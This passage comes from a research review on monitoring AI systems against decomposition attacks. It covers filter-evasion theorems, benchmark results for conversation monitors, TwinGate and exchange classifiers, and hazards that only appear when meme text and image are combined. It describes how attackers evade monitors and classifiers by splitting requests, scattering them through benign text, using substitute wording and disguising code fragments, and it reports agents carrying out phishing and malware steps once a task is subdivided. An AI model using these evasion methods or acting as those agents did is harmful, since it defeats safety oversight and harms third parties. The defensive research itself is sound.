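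All of these theorems concern worst cases, so they show that no filter works for every possible model, but not that filters fail for the models people use. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem is "contrived and deliberately pathological", and two of the other theorems require a model that cooperates with malicious users. They argue, however, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars.

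Some practical evidence also comes from Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which reports that Jaiden Fairoze and other researchers got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial models, including Google's Gemini, because the models could interpret them but the filters could not. Filters tend to be weaker than the models they protect because they have to be fast and cheap to run. The article's conclusion that the results hold for any filter-based system goes too far, because the main theorem establishes only that vulnerable models exist, and the experiment shows only that certain filters had a gap when they were tested.

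The main theorem does not apply to a monitor with as much computing time as the model, since such a monitor can solve any puzzle that the model can. Ball and colleagues object that a service with such a powerful and trustworthy monitor could use it in place of the model. But a small, trusted model that runs for a long time may be able to solve a puzzle without being much good at the user's task, in which case it could not replace the model. The service would still have to decide which prompts to check this way, and by assumption it cannot recognise the harmful ones quickly. It could check a random sample, but it would then catch harmful prompts only in proportion to the size of the sample. The theorems with secret and public keys, and the one about outputs, apply even to monitors stronger than the model.

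A service can avoid the theorems about prompts by checking the model's answers instead, provided the harm is easy to recognise in them. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build in that case, and their theorem about outputs covers only harm that is hard to judge. The harm in a decomposed task may be easy or hard to judge. Each answer may look harmless on its own, but a monitor that has all the answers can try to assemble them and judge the result.

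A user who splits a task must be able to combine the answers, so assembly is usually not difficult in itself. But the user may have a plan or a key that the monitor lacks. Monitors can also fail for much more ordinary reasons than cryptography, and in some experiments they missed attacks even when all the pieces were joined in a single text.

Access to the model's internals offers another way around the theorems about prompts. In those theorems, the model must recover the hidden request before acting on it, so a monitor that could read the model's internal computations might find the request there in plain form. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that safety cannot come from filters that treat the model as a black box. But the monitor would also have to interpret those computations, which researchers can do only in part. Outside monitors usually lack this access. A company that rents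 a model through the internet sees only its inputs and outputs, and if a user divides a task between models from two developers, each developer can inspect only its own model.

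## How do monitors that read whole conversations perform?

A service that hosts an entire conversation can let its monitor see all the parts of a task together. In experiments, language models monitoring this way catch most decomposition attacks, but they often flag them before the agent has done anything harmful. A monitor that reads one message at a time also catches most of the same attacks, so these tests are much easier than the theoretical worst cases.

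### The first tests

In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues released DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks split into benign-looking sub-requests, with *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. The part about AI agents has 583 benign tasks and 582 harmful tasks with the same structure, and people checked how the harmful tasks were split. Their sequential monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of a harmful goal, and stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report that the 2025 study compared ten models as the monitor. A small model that had worked examples in its prompt, or was allowed to reason before answering, beat reasoning models that cost far more to run.

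DecomposedHarm counts a flag as correct if it comes at or before the sub-request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor can get full credit for flagging the first request, when it may have almost no evidence.

Pramod and colleagues reran nine versions of the monitor's prompt on newer models. With Google's Gemma 4 26B, AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, but when the prompt included worked examples, as four versions did, the monitor gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of benign tasks, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within 10%. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, two of those four versions stayed within the limit and caught about 95% of harmful tasks. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore be unusable with another.

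Brown and colleagues set a harder test by using benign and harmful requests on the same subjects. They started with WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge that models almost always answer, and had a model rewrite them into more dangerous questions on the same topics. They kept only those of the 4,800 candidates that capable models agreed on and weak models got wrong. This left 50 biology questions (the refused ones mentioned earlier) and some on cybersecurity. The monitor had to distinguish sub-questions of these new questions from sub-questions of the original WMDP questions.

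On single sub-questions, Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, had an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76. The researchers simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries, kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries in a buffer, and had a model read these together. With the trained Llama Guard as the reader, AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but with the larger Llama 3 70B it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so performance depended on the reader's ability as well as on how many queries it saw.

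The buffer did better than a window over the most recent queries because it kept old suspicious queries. Detection still got worse when harmful queries made up a smaller share of the history. To see why, suppose suspicion scores are independent and normally distributed, and a harmful query outranks a benign one 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.76). The average harmful score is then one standard deviation above the average benign score. If a monitor compares the total score of ten harmful queries with that of ten benign ones, its AUROC is 0.99. If only one query in ten is harmful, the monitor needs a history of about 100 queries to get back to 0.76.

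A buffer that selects queries one at a time also depends on each piece of a task looking at least slightly suspicious on its own. If two pieces look no different from the other 398 queries in a history, a buffer of 30 will contain both only about 0.5% of the time.

### Seventeen monitors on one benchmark

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has about 6,200 recorded conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. It includes the 1,165 agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and a second version of each harmful task that mixes in unrelated benign requests. Another 2,828 conversations involve prompt injection, and 1,644 end with the agent refusing a harmful task. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the output of its tools.

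The researchers tested 14 monitor prompts and three set-ups of guard models such as Llama Guard. The table shows results for six of the prompts with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful tasks the monitor catches when it may flag at most 10% of benign ones. A dash means no threshold met this limit.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUROC, injection | Recall, injection |
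|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message: the action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| Full history: overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | – |
| Full history: the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes extracted from the full history | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| User requests and tool outputs: DecomposedHarm's basic prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 0.511 | – |
| Full history: the same prompt, reworded to judge the latest action | 0.911 | 94% | 0.852 | 73% |

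On decomposition attacks, giving the monitor the full history reduces the share of missed tasks from 22% to 4%. The monitor that works from quotes does almost as well. One call to the model reads the whole history and picks out at least five suspicious passages, and a second call makes the final judgment from only those passages and the user's first message. The first call can choose passages in light of the rest of the conversation, which monitors that each see only one piece cannot do.

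The intent monitor fails on prompt injection because every conversation in that part of the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the benign ones, in which the agent ignores it. The monitor reacts to the instruction either way. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor has to judge how the agent responds to the instruction.

How much of the conversation a monitor read also mattered more than the size of its model. On the original DecomposedHarm tasks, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had an AUROC of 0.941 when it read the full history, while a 27-billion-parameter version had 0.930 when it read one message at a time. All nine models tested both ways had a higher AUROC with the full history, by 0.033 to 0.089.

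Mixing in benign requests lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points with Gemma 4, a much smaller effect than a low share of harmful queries had in Brown and colleagues' simulated histories. There was at most about one extra request between each pair of harmful ones, so the harmful requests still made up a large part of each conversation. The guard models also did well on the original decomposed tasks, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, but their AUROCs fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on prompt injection.

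### Why single messages reveal so much

In this benchmark, flagging a task whenever any of its messages looks suspicious catches 78% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags at most 10% of benign ones, a detection advantage of at least 0.68. If the pieces of a task were like secret shares, a monitor that reads one message at a time would do no better than guessing on a single message.

Such an advantage is much more likely to come from individual messages leaking a good deal of information than purely from how flags cluster, as in the two-bit task. These decompositions are therefore probably far from secret sharing. If clustering were the only cause, harmful and benign tasks would have the same average number of flags, so each flagged benign task would need about eight times as many flags as each flagged harmful one. The benign conversations average 28 messages, about half of them from the agent,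 so the monitor would have to flag more than half of the agent's messages in each flagged benign task and only one in each flagged harmful task.

Some of this leak probably comes from the agent. By the time it writes a message, it has read all the earlier requests, so its message can reflect what they add up to. For example, when an agent says it will email the collected passwords to an outside address, a monitor that reads only this message still gets information about several earlier steps. The advantage would shrink if separate agents did the steps without access to each other's work.

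The way Pramod and colleagues generated the conversations could also have added to the leak. They showed Gemma 4 the user's real goal so that it would interpret ambiguous sub-requests correctly, and it sometimes acted on that goal too early. To check this, they regenerated 50 harmful conversations without showing it the goal. The full-history intent monitor flagged 40 of them, down from 42, and 34 of those 40 were first flagged at a user request, which had not changed. The requests therefore also reveal the goal, at least when a monitor reads them together. They did not repeat the check for the monitor that reads single agent messages, where Gemma 4's knowledge of the goal might matter more.

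The subject of the benign tasks probably matters too. DecomposedHarm's benign tasks are structured like its harmful ones but are otherwise ordinary. In Brown and colleagues' test, benign and harmful questions shared their topics, and a classifier trained on that data reached only 0.76 on single questions. The tests differ in other ways, but recognising dangerous subjects helps a monitor much less when the benign requests are about the same subjects.

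*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, says that how much context a monitor needs depends on how the attacker organises harmful intent. It recommends that monitors update their assessment with each linked message and escalate once the evidence is strong enough.

### When the alarm comes

AUROC and recall credit a monitor for a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation. Pramod and colleagues also measure whether the first flag falls within a *harm window*. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself. It closes at the agent's first tool call after it commits to the user's overall goal.

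In one example, with messages numbered from 0 to 71, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. At message 67 it commits to passing stolen data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68. The window for a timely flag runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at 14 is early because an unsent draft does no harm, and a flag at 71 is late because the attacker already has the data. The median window for decomposed tasks is ten messages long.

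The full-history intent monitor put its first flag inside the window in only 17% of harmful tasks, and the best monitor, which works from extracted quotes, managed 50%. These figures use the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing on the test data. A real service has to set the threshold in advance. When the researchers did this using a separate set of benign tasks, the results were worse for most monitors:

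| Monitor | In the window, best threshold | In the window, threshold set in advance | Too early | Too late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message: the action | 33% | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Full history: overall intent | 17% | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |
| Full history: current action | 43% | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Extracted quotes | 50% | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |

The last three columns also use the thresholds set in advance, which flagged between 8% and 13% of benign tasks.

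The intent monitor's score is low partly because of how the researchers count flags. The monitor scores users' requests as well as the agent's messages, and it often flags a request just before the agent's reply opens the window. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raises its result from 17% to 41%. The researchers also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or searching for someone's login details. Two were on actions that were already harmful, where the label came a few steps late, and one had no basis.

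The timing scores make these results look worse than they are for a service whose main goal is to prevent harm. With the threshold set in advance, the intent monitor flagged 93% of harmful tasks before the window closed and only 1% afterwards. An early flag can still be a problem, because it stops a user when the agent has done no harm and might never have done any.

### Flags on requests that the agent refuses

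To test this, Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful conversations and made three versions of each in which the agent eventually refuses. In one version, it refuses at the point where it would first have committed to something harmful. In another, it refuses where it would have committed to the overall goal, and in the third, somewhere between those two points.

When the agent refused at the first of these points, it had done nothing harmful, so the researchers counted any flag as a false positive. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign tasks, the single-message monitor flagged 28% of these conversations, the full-history action monitor flagged 47%, and the full-history intent monitor flagged 95%.

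The intent monitor even gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent refuses because a series of requests looks like fraud, a monitor that is asked about the user's intent can count the refusal as further evidence of fraud. The action monitor flagged only messages that came before the refusals, which again shows that it reacts to preparation.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the service uses them for. The experiment gave all of these users a harmful goal, so a service that looks for malicious users would want to know about them. A service that uses flags to stop harmful actions gains nothing from these, since the agent was about to refuse, and its reviewers lose time checking them. Because every refused task was harmful, the experiment does not measure how often monitors flag innocent users whose requests an agent refuses by mistake.

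### Later designs

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far and the answer the model is about to send. It tries to find the earliest point at which sending that answer would give the user enough to do harm. It therefore monitors what the user gains more than what the user intends. In principle, it can let a conversation continue even if the requests look suspicious, as long as the answers don't yet give the user enough to do harm.

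Shen and colleagues trained and tested TurnGate on MTID, a dataset of branching attack conversations and closely matched benign ones, with labels for the first answer that enables harm. They report that TurnGate detected harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors while rarely blocking benign users, and that it also worked on new subjects, attack methods and target models. The matched benign conversations make this a harder test than one with unrelated benign tasks.

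*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tests a monitor for image-generation services, meant to catch picture stories whose panels look harmless one by one but together carry a hateful message. Before the service generates each new picture, the monitor evaluates the combined meaning of the user's inputs so far, and it can end the session. It had high recall and very few false positives, both with text prompts alone and when users supplied images.

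*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) works without knowing which user sent which request. It stores a numerical representation of every request the service receives. It uses a small model trained to place the pieces of a harmful task close together in this representation, even when they share little wording, and to keep benign requests away from them. TwinGate blocks a new request if it lies close enough to any earlier one. A second, unmodified model recognises near-copies of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict, so that repeated benign questions do not look like pieces of an attack.

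The researchers tested TwinGate on tasks absent from its training data, drawn from a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It caught more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A task counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one piece, and on average the first block came at about the third piece. A monitor that read a window of recent requests had almost 100 times as many false positives at the same recall, probably because unrelated users' requests filled its window.

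TwinGate's false-positive rate is per request, while Pramod and colleagues' 10% is per conversation. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request means TwinGate interrupts about 1.4% of benign tasks with seven requests, which is still far below 10%. However, Sun, Li and colleagues took their benign requests from general instruction collections and their harmful tasks from safety benchmarks, so TwinGate may succeed partly by recognising dangerous subjects.

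TwinGate can also discard much of its history. When its database is full, it merges similar requests and drops those that have gone longest without a match. Sun, Li and colleagues found that a database a quarter the size of the traffic worked almost as well as an unlimited one, even when other users' requests separated the pieces of a task as widely as possible. Performance dropped noticeably at 15% of the traffic and severely at 10%.

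Another design, Paranoid Monitors, separates tracking a task's pieces from judging them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues built a version that records each request under the capability it provides, then has a model judge the record. Its scores distinguished requests for capabilities that attacks need from ordinary background traffic with an AUROC of 0.989. But recognising such a capability does not establish that the request is part of an attack. When attackers used accounts the service could not link, this version, TwinGate and an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped almost no attacks at acceptable false-positive rates.

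### How well the tests represent real use

The results in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark depend on its generous 10% false-positive limit. With Gemma 4 and a 2% limit, five of the six pairings of the three main monitors with the two attack types had no usable threshold. Even at 10%, a monitor with a high AUROC could have poor recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.945 when it read the full history for intent, but caught only 55% of harmful tasks. Its scores were whole numbers, and a threshold of 9 flagged almost 14% of benign tasks, so the threshold had to be 10.

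The benchmark conversations are also synthetic. A single model wrote all of the agents' messages and tool outputs and knew the goal of each harmful task, so it may have written harmful and benign conversations in subtly different ways. Real tools return errors and irrelevant data, which could make harmful steps harder to recognise or ordinary ones look suspicious. Brown and colleagues also simulated their histories, and they used only 50 biology questions.

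The timing results depend on labels written by another AI model, Claude Opus 5. A second instance of the same model labelled 40 conversations and chose the same opening message for the harm window in 37 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, chose the same message in only 27, and its disagreements with Opus 5 were mostly about whether an action was harmful at all. The labels also varied with the procedure used. Between an earlier round of labelling and the final one, the opening message changed in 294 of the 548 conversations used for the refusal test, and another 42 were labelled in the final round as having no harmful action. The exact timing percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that most early flags fall on preparation.

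Most of these tests also lack an attacker who adapts to the monitor. In a small experiment by Pramod and colleagues, a model rewrote the agent's explanations in 40 decomposed tasks that a monitor had caught. It had up to five attempts per task and received the monitor's reasons as feedback. Only two tasks got past the intent monitor and at most one got past the action monitor. But the attacking model could not change the user's requests or the agent's actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who choose different pieces after the monitor blocks them.

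Sun, Li and colleagues tested TwinGate against attackers who could choose new pieces of a task. TwinGate cut the attacks' success rate from 99% to 9%. Attackers who adapted their requests raised this to at most 18%, even with full access to TwinGate's internals, and further attempts did not help. TwinGate stored the failed attempts, which made later pieces of the same task easier to recognise. This is encouraging evidence about adaptive attackers, but the benign traffic in the test was mostly about different topics from the attacks.

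## What happens when text, images or subagents are checked separately?

A meme can be hateful even when its two pieces, a picture and a line of text, are each harmless. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk. The researchers built a set of 10,000 memes at Facebook AI to test whether classifiers can connect the two pieces.

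For each hateful meme, they looked for "benign confounders", small changes that make it harmless. One replaces the skunk with roses, and another keeps the skunk but changes the text to a plain remark about how skunks smell. A classifier that always flags the original sentence will wrongly flag the version with roses, and one that flags every skunk will wrongly flag the version with the plain remark.

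Half of the memes in the test set are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy:

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only (two versions) | 52–53% | 0.54–0.58 |
| Text only | 62.8% | 0.69 |
| Each separately, with the two scores averaged | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| Both together (best model) | 69.5% | 0.75 |
| People | 84.7% | – |

Averaging the two separate scores gained only 0.4 percentage points over the text alone, less than the variation between training runs. The average gives a central monitor very little information. Neither score records what the picture shows or what the text is about, so the average cannot reflect what the sentence means when paired with the skunk.

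The text alone still helps predict whether a meme is hateful, because the confounders don't fully balance the set. Out of 100 test memes, 40 are hateful only in combination and 10 are hateful because of one piece, nearly always the text. Another 20 put the text of a hateful meme on a harmless picture, 20 put harmless text on the picture from a hateful meme, and 10 are unrelated and harmless. Text from the hateful combinations therefore appears in 40 hateful memes and only 20 harmless ones. A classifier that could recognise all of this text, along with text that is hateful by itself, could classify about 80% of the memes correctly without seeing a picture. In the two-bit task, by contrast, a classifier that sees only one piece can't exceed 50% accuracy.

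### Recognising both pieces but missing the harm

Later models that take both images and text have scored almost perfectly on some tests of joint harm, but these scores can be misleading. *MSTS* (2025) consists of 400 prompts, each with a text and an image whose unsafe meaning is clear only in combination. The model GLM-4.1V classified 99.5% of them correctly. But every prompt in the set is unsafe, so a model that flags everything would score 100%.

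*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys et al., 2026) tested the same model on 8,187 image-text pairs, about a third of them unsafe. Its accuracy was 41%. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, was 52 out of 100. Flagging every pair would score 49. The best of the 17 models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 75, while people scored 91.

Human annotators had rated each image, each text and each combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models were right about 90% of the time when both pieces and the combination were unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when two safe pieces made an unsafe combination. Guessing at random among the three ratings would be right 33% of the time. Answering "borderline" for an unsafe combination counted as wrong, so a service that also reviewed borderline cases would catch more of these pairs than the figures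 suggest.

The models also refused too often when one piece looked unsafe, even if the combination was acceptable. Instructions that reduced these refusals also led the models to miss more unsafe pairs. With one set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe pairs and 62% of borderline pairs, which it should have answered. With another, it refused 54% of unsafe pairs and 10% of borderline ones. It distinguished the two groups better with the second set, but let almost half of the unsafe pairs through.

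Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, looked for the step where models go wrong. In one of their examples, a picture shows a device with banknotes coming out of it, and the caption reads "look like a million bucks". The model described the device and the idiom correctly but missed the combined reference to counterfeiting, so it called the combination harmless. Six models with downloadable weights described the individual pieces adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but correctly explained why the combination was harmful in only 52% to 76% of cases. Another AI model graded these explanations against ones that people had checked.

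The same researchers tested models on pairs of memes in which changing one piece reverses the correct answer. The models classified both memes correctly in at most 35% of 457 pairs that differed only in their text, and in at most 25% of 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs that differed in their picture. Tossing a coin for each meme would get both right in 25% of pairs. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless memes) of 81 on the researchers' own test set and 72 on Hateful Memes. The lower score may be partly due to missing cultural knowledge, since many real memes refer to films, politicians or events, and the researchers designed their set to avoid such references.

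Part of the problem may be the threshold at which models call an input unsafe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of inputs that differ in their images. The models recognised what the images showed in 48 to 51 pairs but gave the right safety verdict on both inputs in only 15 to 28. Their scores still ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83, so the scores reflected some of the evidence, and a different threshold might use it better. In Palaskar and colleagues' results, the model had judged both pieces correctly in only 34% of the errors about combinations. The rest involved a mistake about at least one piece.

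A good joint classifier can be of little use if separate filters block the input first. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) sent GPT-4o mini about 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, and it refused 144. When they resent those 144 as pictures without the text, it still refused 72, including a popular, harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. They attributed the other 72 refusals to a filter that reads only text. But they never sent the text alone, so some of those refusals may have been reactions to the combination. The experiment is therefore good evidence of false alarms about pictures, but much weaker evidence of a separate text filter.

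Developers also train classifiers for combined inputs. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, checks text and images together against an operator's written rules. Its developers report the best average F1 in each of six benchmark groups, which cover 35 datasets. These averages are weak evidence of how well *SingGuard* detects joint harm, because few datasets isolate such harm. Of eight earlier benchmarks that the developers compared with their own, only one tested for intent hidden across text and image, and it did so only partially. *CSR-Bench* (2026) points out that many earlier safety tests use examples in which one modality is already unsafe, so a model can answer them without combining modalities.

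### Reading an answer next to its question

A chatbot's prompt and answer also form a pair. An answer such as "the second one, but twice as much" means almost nothing without the prompt, so a classifier that reads only answers can't reliably interpret it. Reading only prompts means classifying the exchange before the answer exists.

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people got past them. One was to scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so that the prompt classifier missed it. The other was to get the model to write its answer in substitute terms that the answer classifier could not interpret. These methods can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science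 questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

Their replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the prompt and then the answer in small batches as the model writes it, with the conversation so far as context. This can help even when the prompt looked harmless, because the model often has to reassemble the scattered request before answering it, and the reassembled request appears in the answer.

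Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack this system and others using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of the questions answered at least half as fully as an unprotected model would answer them:

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary queries refused | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) |
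|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable and the attacks independent, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. It also used a larger model to check answers than the separate classifiers did, which may account for some of the improvement. But other results also favor the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got all eight questions answered,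 after an average of 27 hours of work, while only one attack on the exchange classifier did, after 100 hours.

The last two systems save computation by running only a lightweight check on most exchanges. In the final version, a probe calculates a weighted sum of values that the protected model already computes internally. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Nobody found an attack on this version that got all eight questions answered at half the detail of an unprotected model.

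The system needs the whole exchange in one place and access to the model's internals. It does not address a task split across separate conversations, where each question and answer may be ordinary.

### Why subagents carry out what the model would refuse

Companies also rely on the model inside an agent to refuse harmful work. This model is not a monitor in the sense used here, because it is part of the system that does the work, but it is limited in the same way by what it can see. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In each of their 300 tasks, the user's instruction is harmless, but the situation makes the task dangerous. For instance, the website may be a fake login page, or a document the user wants forwarded may contain passwords.

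Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. In CoAct-1, one model, the orchestrator, divides the job into subtasks and another carries them out on the screen. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Claude carrying out the subtasks, the figure rose to 92.7%. Claude rarely refused a subtask, and with Claude in both roles the system still did worse than Claude alone.

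To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused at the first step when working alone, but that the combined system had never refused. They gave Claude different descriptions of the same tasks:

| What Claude received | Tasks with a harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All of the orchestrator's subtasks, joined in order | 79.1% |
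| An instruction that the model had reconstructed from the subtasks and the first screenshot | 86.1% |

Joining the subtasks did not restore the refusals. In one example, Claude recognised an email as a phishing attempt when it had the original instruction, but when given only the separate steps, it followed them and ran a malicious program from the same email. The orchestrator's subtasks describe what to click and type, and may leave out the purpose that made the situation look suspicious. A monitor that collects all the subtasks still lacks whatever the orchestrator left out, so it should also see the user's original instruction.

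The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose the 43 tasks for this contrast, so the difference would probably be smaller on a random selection. Claude also saw the screen in every condition, so it always had some evidence of danger. Since the users had no harmful purpose, the experiment shows how dividing a task can weaken a model's caution, but it doesn't measure how well someone could use the method deliberately.

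The orchestrator refused more often when subtasks were larger. On 80 other tasks, it refused 5 when each subtask allowed at most two actions, but 15 when it had to describe the whole task as one subtask of up to 20 actions. Writing out the full plan exposed the danger more often than planning a few clicks at a time. The model carrying out the subtasks refused only one or two tasks in either case.

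A separate monitor called MirrorGuard, which checks the screen and the agent's reasoning at every step, prevented many more harmful outcomes. On 50 tasks chosen for being especially difficult, it cut one small agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, a false-positive rate of 47%.

### Testing whether the pieces fit together

Hu and Wang separated the effect of splitting an attack from that of making its fragments look ordinary. In their main experiments, three agents each contribute a fragment of a report, and a final agent assembles the fragments into a program that steals login details, then runs the program. The researchers kept the program the same and varied how much of it was visible in each fragment.

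One of their monitors checks whether data visibly travels from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. Its AUROC was 1.000 when that path was visible and 0.500 when it was hidden. Another compares each fragment's statistics with those of normal fragments. Its AUROC was at least 0.86 when the fragments looked odd, but fell to about 0.60 when they read like ordinary sentences.

They repeated the comparison on AgentDojo with the benchmark's own attack detector, so that the result would not depend on a detector they had built. This detector's AUROC fell from above 0.8 to about 0.50 once each fragment looked benign. Its average score for the disguised fragments was 0.046, almost the same as the 0.049 for real benign ones. Joining the fragments into one text left the AUROC at about 0.50, even though the detector now had all of them.

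A different test, which checks whether the same fragments can be grouped and ordered to form a single object, scored 1.000. The fragments therefore did contain evidence of the attack in how they fit together, which the detector had not learned to assess. The test follows a fixed rule suited to these particular attacks, so its perfect score does not show that it would find unfamiliar ones.

Hu and Wang also trained a monitor on benign reports alone. The monitor reads the joined text and measures how unusual it is, mainly by how much of it looks like program code. Its average AUROC over four kinds of fragments was 0.874, but it caught only 25% of attacks when allowed to flag 5% of benign reports, and 6% when allowed to flag 1%.

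This result does not prove that a monitor had to see the fragments together, because a simple check for code in single fragments had an AUROC of 1.000. Each fragment in that test contained a continuous stretch of the program, and the statistical monitor that scored about 0.50 failed to detect it. By the bound described earlier, an AUROC of 1.000 requires a total variation distance of 1 for a single piece, which is the maximum, whereas the distance for a single secret share is 0.

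In a supplementary test that varied the number of fragments, the monitor that reads them one at a time caught no attacks with two, three or five fragments (AUROC 0.000), but caught 90% with ten (AUROC 0.972). An AUROC of zero means that every attack scored lower than every benign case, so reversing the scores would separate them perfectly. The fragments therefore do contain a difference between attacks and benign cases, but someone can use it only if they know in advance that the scores are reversed.

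The most demanding experiment measured how many of 50 disguised attacks each monitor would block before the program ran. The researchers set the monitors to flag about 5% of benign cases:

| What the monitor has | Attacks blocked out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All the fragments, as written | 0 |
| All the fragments and a set of standard decoding tools | 0 |
| All the fragments, with a language model searching for what they conceal | 6 |
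| The full record, read by a trained attack detector | 10 |
| All the fragments and the type of disguise used | 50 |

The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged 76% of the attacks as containing something hidden, but it also flagged 34% of the benign cases. It mostly reconstructed the hidden program incorrectly, and it sometimes produced code from innocent reports. The monitor in the last row succeeded because the researchers gave it the type of disguise to expect. They present it as an upper limit on monitor performance, since a real service would rarely have that information. Without an effective monitor, the four models used as agents completed the attack in 58% to 100% of runs, and the two largest did so every time.

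High benchmark scores can also mislead. On R-Judge, the length-only classifier mentioned earlier had an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier that read the content, and it still had 0.895 on types of tasks that were missing from its training data. Anyone who tests a new monitor on such a benchmark should therefore first check how well a length-only classifier scores.

### From programs to plain language

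A monitor can reassemble code more easily than plain language, because it can automatically check whether the fragments form a program that can run. There is no such test for a harmful plan written in plain language, because its parts can be in any order and many other combinations of ordinary sentences also make sense.

Hu and Wang used a harmful instruction in plain language to test the monitor trained on benign reports. A stricter version that ignores formatting had an AUROC of 0.956 on a program but only 0.406 on the instruction, which contained no code for it to detect. They compared only one program and one instruction, so the exact numbers mean little. The monitor also failed on innocent programming work, where its AUROC was 0.090 because real code looked more like code than the disguised attack did. Coding assistants routinely produce such work, so this monitor would flag their ordinary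 users ahead of attackers.

Hu and Wang suggest that for other types of harm, a monitor may have to assemble something else, such as a plan, a set of permissions or a belief that several messages together would create. Their theorem also applies to these cases because it doesn't depend on what the pieces contain. But their experiments don't show that a monitor could recover the evidence in these cases as completely as it did with programs.

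The language models that monitor whole conversations recognise many harmful plans in plain language, but in those tests the single messages already reveal a great deal. Memes and their harmless counterparts are closer to the hard case, where the harm depends on how the pieces combine, and training on them has not produced a general ability to connect picture and text. Saha and colleagues tested a classifier called ProCap, which had a macro-F1 of 81 on the type of memes it was trained on but 47 on Hateful Memes, where guessing gives 50. They then trained models with rewards for both reaching the right verdict and explaining how the picture and text combine. This improved results in 81% of the tests on unfamiliar datasets, by an average of 2.5 points.

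## What can a service do when it cannot link the requests?

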